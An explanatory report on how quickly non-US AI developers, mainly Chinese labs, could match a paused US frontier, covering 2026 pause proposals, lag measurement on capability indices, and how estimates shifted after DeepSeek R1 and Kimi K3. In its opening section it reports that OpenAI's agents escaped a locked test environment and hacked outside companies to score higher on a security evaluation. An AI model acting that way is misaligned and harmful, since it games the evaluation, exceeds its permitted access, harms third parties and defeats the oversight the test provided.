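# How quickly a follower would overtake a paused US AI frontier

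## The question and the terms it needs

The catch-up time of a paused AI frontier is the number of months a developer behind the leaders would need to build models as capable as theirs, counted from the day the leaders stop improving them. In the usual scenario, the leading US laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, stop work on stronger models while developers elsewhere continue. The question is how long the American lead would then last, because that limits how much time the United States could gain by stopping alone.

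The frontier is the most capable set of AI models at a given date. A stopped frontier is the level of the best US models on the day US laboratories halt capability work. A follower is a developer that is behind the frontier and keeps working after that day. Most of the likely followers are Chinese. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu do little besides AI, while Alibaba and ByteDance have large internet businesses to pay for their models. Huawei designs AI chips as well as models. The usual candidate outside China is Mistral, in Paris. Moonshot drew the most attention in 2026. Its Kimi K3 model ranked third in the world in July, shortly after its release, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

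### Why the question became practical in 2026

Proposals to pause AI go back at least to 2023, but for some years they came mostly from sceptics and academics. In the summer of 2026 people inside the laboratories took them up. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a security evaluation. A week later employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they wanted the US government to help build tools to slow AI development, should that ever become necessary. The letter left open when to use those tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories also accepted that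 no laboratory could slow down by itself under "intense competitive pressure".

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that the July break-in had shown what a group of more capable misaligned agents might do. His plan has three steps: placing outside evaluators in each company, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

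Critics objected within days that pausing or slowing AI development would help China. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China, according to a Reuters report relayed by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. An opinion piece by Leavy (2026) was headlined *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he still wants to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarised Amodei's answer to the objection as being that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

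How much time is enough depends on what it is for. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI scenarios and forecasts, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, judged the US lead to be far shorter than that. He would still pause AI research as soon as possible, as a signal to China, and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have US companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Both men need an estimate of how quickly a follower would catch up, and Lifland's fallback would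 require a new one every few months.

### What a follower's progress is made of

Five terms recur in almost every such estimate.

Compute is the computing capacity developers use to train, run and experiment with models. In practice, that means chips, data centres and electricity. The more chips a company uses to serve customers, the fewer it has left for research, so the size of its stock only partly indicates its research capacity.

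Algorithmic progress is the discovery of methods that need less compute to reach a given capability. A follower with a fixed stock of chips can therefore catch up with a paused frontier, given enough time and ideas.

Diffusion is the part of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's published papers, products, former employees, or model outputs. The rest comes from the follower's own research. When the leader pauses, that research can continue as before, but diffusion can draw only on work the leader has already done.

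Distillation is one channel of diffusion, and means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It was already in dispute before the July letter. Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. The company that published it cannot take it back, so if a halt came after the release, everyone else would still have a working copy to build on.

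### Lag, capability gap and catch-up time

People tend to describe a lead in months, as in "China is six months behind". This figure is the lag, the number of months since the leader had the follower's current capability. The capability gap is the difference between leader and follower in points on a capability scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI fits to the results of many benchmarks. Any single scale hides differences between fields. A follower may be level with the leader in programming and well behind in science, and its score will average the two. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks what the whole debate means by leading, including on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long.

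Catch-up time is the number of months a follower needs to reach a frontier that has stopped advancing. It is easy to confuse with the lag, but the two can differ.

Suppose that a leader and a follower each gain 2 points a month and that the gap between them is 12 points. The lag is 6 months, because the leader was at the follower's present level 6 months ago. If the leader halted and the follower kept gaining 2 points a month, it would catch up in 6 months, so the catch-up time would equal the lag. But suppose that only 1 of those 2 points comes from the follower's own research, and the other from diffusion, which shrinks as less remains to learn from the leader. If diffusion shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, catching up takes a little over 8 months. If the halt somehow ended diffusion immediately, it would take 12 months. Catch-up time can also be shorter than the lag. A follower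 that bought enough chips at the moment of the halt to gain 4 points a month would catch up in 3 months.

The same spread appears in a fuller model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of what an agreement to pause AI would need, assumes that the follower is six months behind and would take 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the paper is not independent evidence that catching up would take 12 months. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, its catch-up time in the model would fall to 4.4 months. The same measured lag can therefore fit very different forecasts, depending on how the follower has been keeping up.

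Overtaking means building a model clearly stronger than the stopped frontier, and it takes longer than matching. In the example above, a follower that has drawn level has nothing more to learn from the leader, so it gains only 1 point a month from its own research. A model 4 points above the stopped frontier would arrive 4 months after the match, about a year after the halt. Forecasters who write that China would "pass" the United States do not always say whether they mean matching or overtaking, or how large a lead counts as clearly stronger.

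### Three kinds of halt

The word "pause" covers at least three policies: no new training, no new releases, and a slowdown. They leave a follower with different targets.

Under the strictest kind of policy, such as the first proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, laboratories stop training stronger models, including models for internal use. The government could, for example, require companies to use all of their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. Some progress would continue, since companies could stockpile data for later training and their engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. But the frontier would barely move, so "catch-up time" would simply mean the time a follower needs to reach it.

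A company can also stop a training run but let its researchers carry on, which is a much weaker measure. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reported that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, such a delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days if research continues. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect. A forecast of what would happen if US laboratories stopped training should therefore specify whether research stops as well.

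During a halt to releases, laboratories keep building stronger models internally, so only the public frontier, the best of the released models, stands still. A follower could match the public frontier within months and still be as far behind the best unreleased models as before. It would also run short of new model outputs to train on, because it cannot distil a model it cannot query.

Amodei proposed a slowdown. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so Johnson's case against a moratorium was a reply to a stronger proposal than the one in the essay that set off the debate. One way to slow down is a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei suggests a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the longer period, applied from January 2027 to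 every improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The most far-reaching proposal is the AI Futures Project's plan for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reported that the plan would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040.

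If the leader slows down instead of pausing, the follower may never catch up. In the earlier example, the gap is 12 points and the follower's own research adds 1 point a month. If the leader slows from 2 points a month to 1.5, the gap shrinks and settles at 6 points. If the leader slows to half a point a month, the follower catches up after about 13 months, at a higher level than the leader had reached when it began to slow. Gan proves for this simple case that a leader stays ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. A slower leader eventually loses its lead, unless it reaches its goal first.

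The answer also depends on who pauses. The forecasts discussed here assume that every leading US laboratory stops. If only one did, its American rivals would pass it long before any Chinese developer did, because the leading US laboratories are so close together in capability.

### Released and unreleased models

Outsiders can measure only the models they can use, and US laboratories have stronger ones. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reported that by November many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. According to Raw Story's account of that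 report, *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026), both companies have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones.

A lag measured on public models may therefore understate the real one. Suppose the best Chinese model is six months behind the best public US model, and a US laboratory has an internal model three months ahead of that. If the Chinese developer has released its best model, its true lag is nine months. If it is also holding back a model three months better than its public one, the true lag is six months. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much followers hold back, so the size of the correction is uncertain, but it probably lengthens the lag.

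The reserve would also make it harder to judge a follower's progress during a halt. Laboratories that stopped all capability work could still release models they had already built, so the public frontier would keep rising for a while after the real one had stopped. Someone who watched only public models might think the follower was losing ground when it was gaining. A follower could also steal from the reserve. The AI Futures Project considers US companies far from secure against the intelligence services of a large state. A follower that stole the weights of an unreleased model, and had the chips to run it, would match the stopped frontier on the day of the theft.

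## How far behind the best non-US models are

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best public US ones. No laboratory in any other country comes close. The figures for China differ partly because analysts compare different models on different tests, and partly because they convert score gaps into months differently.

### From scores to months

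Analysts measure a follower's lag by scoring both sides' models on the same scale and counting the months since the leader first reached the follower's current score.

Finding a common scale is harder than it sounds. Developers stop using a benchmark once every new model does well on it, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few tests in common. The ECI gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes how it works. Each AI model gets one number, its capability $C$. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty $D$, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope $a$, which sets how sharply scores rise around that point. The expected score is then

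$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

and Epoch AI picks the values of $C$, $D$ and $a$ that best fit all the scores on record. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises one point about every 26 days.

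Laboratories release models every few weeks or months, so the leader has rarely had exactly the follower's score. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, has an ECI of 157.3. Its score falls between those of two US models, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released February 5) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released March 5). There are three ways to deal with this mismatch.

Counting from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex, the next US model below K3, gives a lag of 5.3 months. This is slightly too long because K3 is the better model. Counting from GPT-5.4 Pro, the next model above, gives 4.4 months, which is too short because K3 has not matched it. A third method is to fit a trend line to the US frontier and count from the date it reaches K3's score. Epoch's line reached that score around February 10, which gives a lag of 5.1 months. A trend line evens out the luck of release dates, but it also smooths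 over any real change of pace.

scaling01 made the same calculation the day after K3's launch, with a preliminary score of 155.5, and got the same range of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The trend-line figure was longer, at 6.1 months, because scaling01 fitted a line to the Chinese models too. One unusually good release barely moves such a line, so this method measures how far behind Chinese developers usually are and gives K3 itself little weight.

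All of these estimates are imprecise. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points. Even if the US trend line were exact, that interval would allow a lag of anywhere from about three to seven months, so a one-month difference between two published estimates means very little.

The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. A follower's lag grows by one month every month between its releases, then drops when its next model comes out. Epoch's data up to September 1 contain no Chinese model better than K3, so K3's lag had grown from 5.1 months to 6.7 by that date. News reports usually appear on the day of a release, when the lag is shortest.

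### The main measurements

Averaging over many days avoids that problem. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese score and measured how long ago the best US score was last no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The newest models in the comparison date from December 2025, so it does not cover the Chinese releases of 2026.

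A second study by Epoch AI covers January 1 to May 28, 2026. It compared open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US ones are closed, so the result is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the countries. Open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, and by 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11).

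Those two numbers seem inconsistent. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take nearly seven months to gain 8 points.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defines catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results (bootstrapping). It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations, so a model can pass while its best estimate is still clearly lower. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The last month probably comes from rounding and from using a straight line to approximate a frontier that moved in uneven steps.

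So four months is close to the shortest lag that the scores allow, while six or seven is the better central estimate. The choice of test also explains an oddity in Epoch's own record. Using the 5% rule, it had earlier found an average lag of only three months for open models between January 2023 and October 2025, nearly the same period for which its US–China comparison gives seven. (US companies such as Meta also published strong open models in those years, which would have shortened the open-weight lag.)

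The US government estimates a longer gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model about eight months behind the frontier. Hong reported in Digital Today that CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and judged V4 Pro the best Chinese model so far. V4 Pro's results were close to those of GPT-5, which had come out eight and a half months earlier.

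CAISI is not neutral, since NIST describes it as a key element in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But Epoch, which has no such mandate, reached much the same result for V4 Pro, giving it 149.2 points, just under GPT-5's 150. The two organisations disagree about which Chinese model was best. Epoch gives a higher score, 151.0 points, to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released four days before V4 Pro. Measured from the US models scoring just above and just below it, K2.6 was between 5.0 and 6.4 months behind. Much of the difference between "eight months" and "four months" therefore comes from choosing a different Chinese model and a different rule for ties.

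### Gaps in per cent

Some widely quoted figures express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7% on Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. If the top rating is about 1,500, 2.7% is about 40 points, and a model with a 40-point lead should win about 56% of votes against the other model. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the expected share of votes unchanged but cut the gap to 1.6%. The percentage depends on an arbitrary zero point and cannot be converted into months.

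Arena votes are also a poor measure of ability on hard tasks, because most visitors ask questions that many models can answer well, and they vote partly on style. A model that could do a week of research unaided would win few extra votes for it.

Bloomberg Intelligence tracks a different percentage gap between US and Chinese AI. It fell from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3%, the lowest on record, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

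Such gaps can shrink even when the follower gains no ground, because most tests have a maximum score. If two models stay exactly one unit of capability apart on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the follower scores 50% when the leader scores 73%, and 87% when the leader reaches 95%. The gap falls from 23 percentage points to 8. The ECI corrects for this and shows much less catching up. scaling01 found that Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year and Zhipu's 16.2, against 14.3 for OpenAI's and 18.1 for Anthropic's, even without Claude Mythos. At such similar rates, the lag should stay roughly the same.

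### How long US models stood unmatched

The same data can be used to measure how long it took a Chinese model to match a given US model. The lags below are calculated from the release dates and scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. They use two definitions of a match, a score within one point and a score at least as high.

| US model | Released | ECI | First Chinese model within one point | Months | First Chinese model at least as high | Months |
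|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | Qwen2-72B | 15 | Qwen2.5-72B | 18 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 5 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 7 | Kimi K2.5 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8 | GLM-5.1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 | 5 | Kimi K3 | 5 |

GPT-4's lead was unusually long. Epoch's own count is 14 months, based on an earlier version of the scores in which a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024. No later model in the table stayed ahead for ten months. Some models outside the table were matched sooner. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's original R1 passed it a little over four months later. R1 led many experts to shorten their estimates of China's lag.

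After GPT-4, the time non-US models took to match US models shows no clear trend. It went from seven months to nine, then eight, then five, though the five-month figure is based on a single release. As of September 1, no non-US model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro, which was released six months earlier, in March 2026.

### The best laboratory outside the US and China

Mistral is the highest-scoring developer outside the US and China in Epoch's data, and it is much further behind than the leading Chinese developers. Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, has an ECI of 142.5, almost the same as OpenAI's o1, which was then 16 months old. The US trend line had passed that level 15 months earlier. Medium 3.5 scored 19 points below the best US model at the time, more than twice the average gap for open-weight models that spring.

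Mistral used to be closer to the frontier. In July 2024 Mistral Large 2 scored 127.5, almost level with a version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI had released three and a half months earlier. Since then Mistral's best score has risen by about 8.5 points a year, while the frontier has risen by 14. Followers do not automatically keep pace, and for now the developers most likely to catch a paused US frontier are Chinese.

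### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the figures for autumn 2026

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on October 23. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model has the same base as K3 and mainly adds far more reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertised major advances in coding, 3D modelling and financial research. Maier warned that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's numbers until it published the weights, which it had promised by November 4.

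However, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that early results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed the model above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores.

Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index. Its predecessor, K3, had scored 57, within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). Unless Artificial Analysis changed the make-up of the index in between, the gap widened over the autumn even though Moonshot had a better model, presumably because US laboratories had released still better ones.

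EconoTimes also reported that K3.1 Pro took only 93 days to reach the level of a closed US model on the Progress Index, a separate scale. This match time is shorter than any in the table. The gap could still be widening if that US model was no longer the best, or if the two indices measure different skills.

The season's longest estimate comes from Ahmed (2026), who wrote on November 27 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months because of export controls, immature chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. This is a warning about how large the lag could become, so it does not contradict the shorter measurements of the current lag. Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind in a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

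### Reasons to think the lag is longer

Developers can train a model for the kinds of questions in public benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its general ability. Epoch lists this as one reason its four-month figure may be too low, noting that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen.

K3's measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and none tested long documents, advanced mathematics or hacking. The Intelligence Index has a similar emphasis, with 58% of its weight on agents and short coding tasks. On that index, scaling01 measured a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months for K3, less than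 a third of the lag on the ECI. On FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

Hacking tests showed a similar weakness. In July the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). It included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.2 shows the weakness even more clearly. On many of the coding benchmarks that Zhipu reported, it came close to Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. In the British institute's simulated networks, it was only on a par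 with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old, according to scaling01.

A poor result in one field does not prove that a developer tuned its model for the others, because companies also have different priorities. Chinese models match or beat US models on some tests. K3 came first on a test of building attractive web pages and was level with Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, a skill that speeds up AI research. Hacking scores have become a worse guide to what Moonshot can do, because the company deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. But Chinese models have mostly done worse than their headline scores suggest on tests that are hard, private or outside the usual range. A follower that had matched a paused frontier only on public benchmarks would therefore still need to improve to catch up.

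Unreleased models are the other reason, and Mythos suggests how much they matter. Anthropic's employees began using a version of it on February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI at 161, one point above the figure for Fable 5 at the time, and Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Public models therefore took about three and a half months to come within a point of Mythos, or less if the February version was weaker than the one Anthropic later described. If US laboratories were always that far ahead of their own releases, K3's lag at launch would have been eight or nine months instead of five, minus Moonshot's lead over its own releases. scaling01 also thinks that US laboratories test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which could add another month.

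## How DeepSeek R1 changed estimates of China's lag

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a well-known mathematics contest. Estimates with known dates only partly support the many accounts that say experts then stopped measuring China's lag in years and began measuring it in months.

### Estimates before R1

In late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and Washington began restricting chip exports, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead of China, according to Chow (2026) in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said "we're a couple of years ahead of China" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the lead at "two or three years probably" and called that an eternity,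 in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*.

These estimates overstated the lag. If China had been two years behind, its developers would have matched GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, in about March 2025. But Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within a point of GPT-4's ECI score in June 2024.

Two months before R1, and earlier than most people, Eric Schmidt concluded that China was closer to the United States than he had thought. In a late 2024 interview, he recalled thinking that China was two to two and a half years behind and said "I'm now wrong", citing two new Chinese models, one of them Qwen (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*). On November 18, he told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind China, the opposite of what he had said there a year earlier (Mao and Patel, 2024, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt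 Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*). He had expected chip controls to hold China back, but said Chinese firms "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off".

Before R1, Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's China business and now heads the Chinese startup 01.AI, was already estimating China's lag in months. In September 2024 he put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind and the weaker ones about 15, according to NBC New York. In October he put the lag at five months, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). He was launching 01.AI's model Yi-Lightning, which had just passed the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in a ranking based on users' votes. Five months appears to be the time between those two releases, so the figure probably described only one model on one leaderboard.

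### What R1 showed

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, R1 scored 79.8% and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%. The difference is less than a fifth of one problem, out of 30 that year. R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

DeepSeek also published the weights and the method, while OpenAI had kept its method for o1 secret. Any developer with a strong base model could now try DeepSeek's recipe. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, reports that a first attempt, R1-Zero, reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples in a more readable, conversational style, then applied reinforcement learning. It next fine-tuned the model on selected outputs and material that needed no reasoning. A second round of reinforcement learning made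 the model more helpful, less harmful and better at reasoning.

R1 still did not match o1 in every area. On the ECI, only the revised version of May 2025 came within a point of o1.

### The argument over cost

Much of the excitement about R1 came from comparing DeepSeek's reported training cost of about $5.6 million for V3, R1's base model, with the billions that US companies were spending. If that comparison had been fair, chips would hardly matter, and export controls could do little to preserve the American lead.

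The comparison was unfair. Bank of America called the training-run figure "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei's late January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, accepted the figure for the training run but pointed to DeepSeek's total spending. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that total was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had.

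Amodei then argued that even the training run was no cheaper than the trend predicted. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold each year. V3 came most of a year after comparable US models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he judged it worse than them by a factor of about two in effective training cost. Together, these two factors imply that a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the US ones. At $6 million, V3 would have beaten the trend only if Sonnet had cost more than $48 million. Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's".

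The fourfold rate is the weak point. Amodei also cited his own team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which covered algorithmic progress alone. At that rate, V3 should have been only about 3.4 times cheaper than Sonnet, and it would have beaten the trend if Sonnet had cost more than about $20 million. Amodei had reasons to prefer the higher rate, since progress had probably sped up and the older figure left out better hardware. But he also headed a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, and outsiders could not check what Sonnet had cost.

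### Two readings of the release

In March 2025, Lee cut his estimate of China's lag to about three months, down from six to nine, citing DeepSeek's more efficient use of chips and algorithms (Free Malaysia Today, *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder*, 2025). The News International quotes him as applying the estimate to "some of the core technologies" and saying that China was ahead in certain areas.

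Amodei thought V3 was the real achievement and that it was "close to the performance of US models 7-10 months older". He counted from the training of Sonnet to the training of V3. Their releases, in June and December 2024, were only six months apart, though Sonnet was also the better model. R1 impressed him less. He argued that developers were still spending very little on reinforcement learning for reasoning, so going from $100,000 to $1 million produced huge gains, and a company with a good base model could copy o1 cheaply. He called this a "crossover point" that would pass once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions. He took no position on whether DeepSeek had also trained on OpenAI's outputs. In February he told ChinaTalk that people were "way overreacting". He thought the news was that one Chinese company had joined three to five US companies at or near the frontier, and he said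 that whether it stayed there would depend on chips.

The lag grew again during 2025, as Amodei's view implied. Chinese developers had taken five months to come within a point of o1, but they took eight to come within a point of GPT-5. Amodei's estimate of seven to ten months therefore fit the following year much better than Lee's estimate of three.

His description of a single Chinese competitor was out of date by November 2025. That month, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading US ones. CAISI also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier. Several companies could still make good reasoning models, and more were doing so, at a lag of seven or eight months.

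By spring 2026, expert estimates had settled in the same range. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, said at a hearing that people generally considered China about seven months behind, according to AEI. Chan told a House committee in April that the lag was "several months or more", and CAISI estimated eight months. These figures were roughly the same as Lee's estimate from September 2024, before the alarm about R1.

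### Kimi K3 and the second round of revisions

Estimates of China's lag fell again, and faster, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. On July 18, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes him as writing that a gap of six to eight months had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of Arena, was used to hearing that the gap was six to nine months but now thought it might be two or three, according to Guancha's *中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese summary of American coverage. That same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive had put the gap at six to 12 months.

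Amodei had not expected a Chinese model as close to the best US ones as Kimi K3 for at least another six months, and Elon Musk had suggested early 2027 (Gordon, 2026, *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*). The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response to K3 an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the earlier one to DeepSeek (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*). Others used K3 to argue for what they already wanted. For example, David Sacks, who advises President Trump, warned against regulation, while the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*).

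| | Before R1 | Between R1 and Kimi K3 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | China 2–3 years behind (2024), then ahead (November 2024) | – | About 6 months behind (October 2026) |
| Kai-Fu Lee | 6–9 months (September 2024), then 5 (October 2024) | About 3 months in some core technologies (March 2025) | – |
| US Commerce Department | A couple of years (Raimondo, December 2023) | About 8 months (CAISI, spring 2026) | – |
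| Dario Amodei | – | 7–10 months, for V3 (January 2025); 6–12 months, for the most dangerous hacking skills (May 2026) | – |
| Ion Stoica | – | 6–9 months, as the usual view | 2–3 months (July 2026) |
| Ryan Fedasiuk | – | 6–8 months, as the usual view | A matter of weeks (July 2026) |

China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026) reported Schmidt's latest estimate of the gap as six months, and reported him as saying that it had been one to two years until a year or two ago. That account is much smoother than the one he gave at the time, since in November 2024 he said China was ahead.

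### Correction or overreaction

People who had said China was years behind were right to revise their estimates, but they already had reason to do so seven months before R1, when Qwen nearly matched GPT-4. Schmidt then erred in the other direction, since no Chinese model of late 2024 outperformed the best US models on the ECI.

Lee's revision, by contrast, made his estimate less accurate. His original estimate of six to nine months already fitted Epoch AI's long-run average, and he cut it to three. R1's four-month lag was short for a follower but within the usual range, and one such release is weak evidence that the average has changed.

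K3 justified a larger revision. On the ECI, its lag at launch was roughly three months shorter than the time Chinese developers had needed to match GPT-5. Stoica cut his estimate of the lag by four to six months, and Fedasiuk removed nearly all of the lag. Their revisions fit better with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where K3 was only weeks behind. Some of the apparent collapse of the lag in July therefore came from a change in how people measured it. The older estimates of six to nine months came from broader tests, or from no particular test, and people compared them with K3's rank on the lists where it did best.

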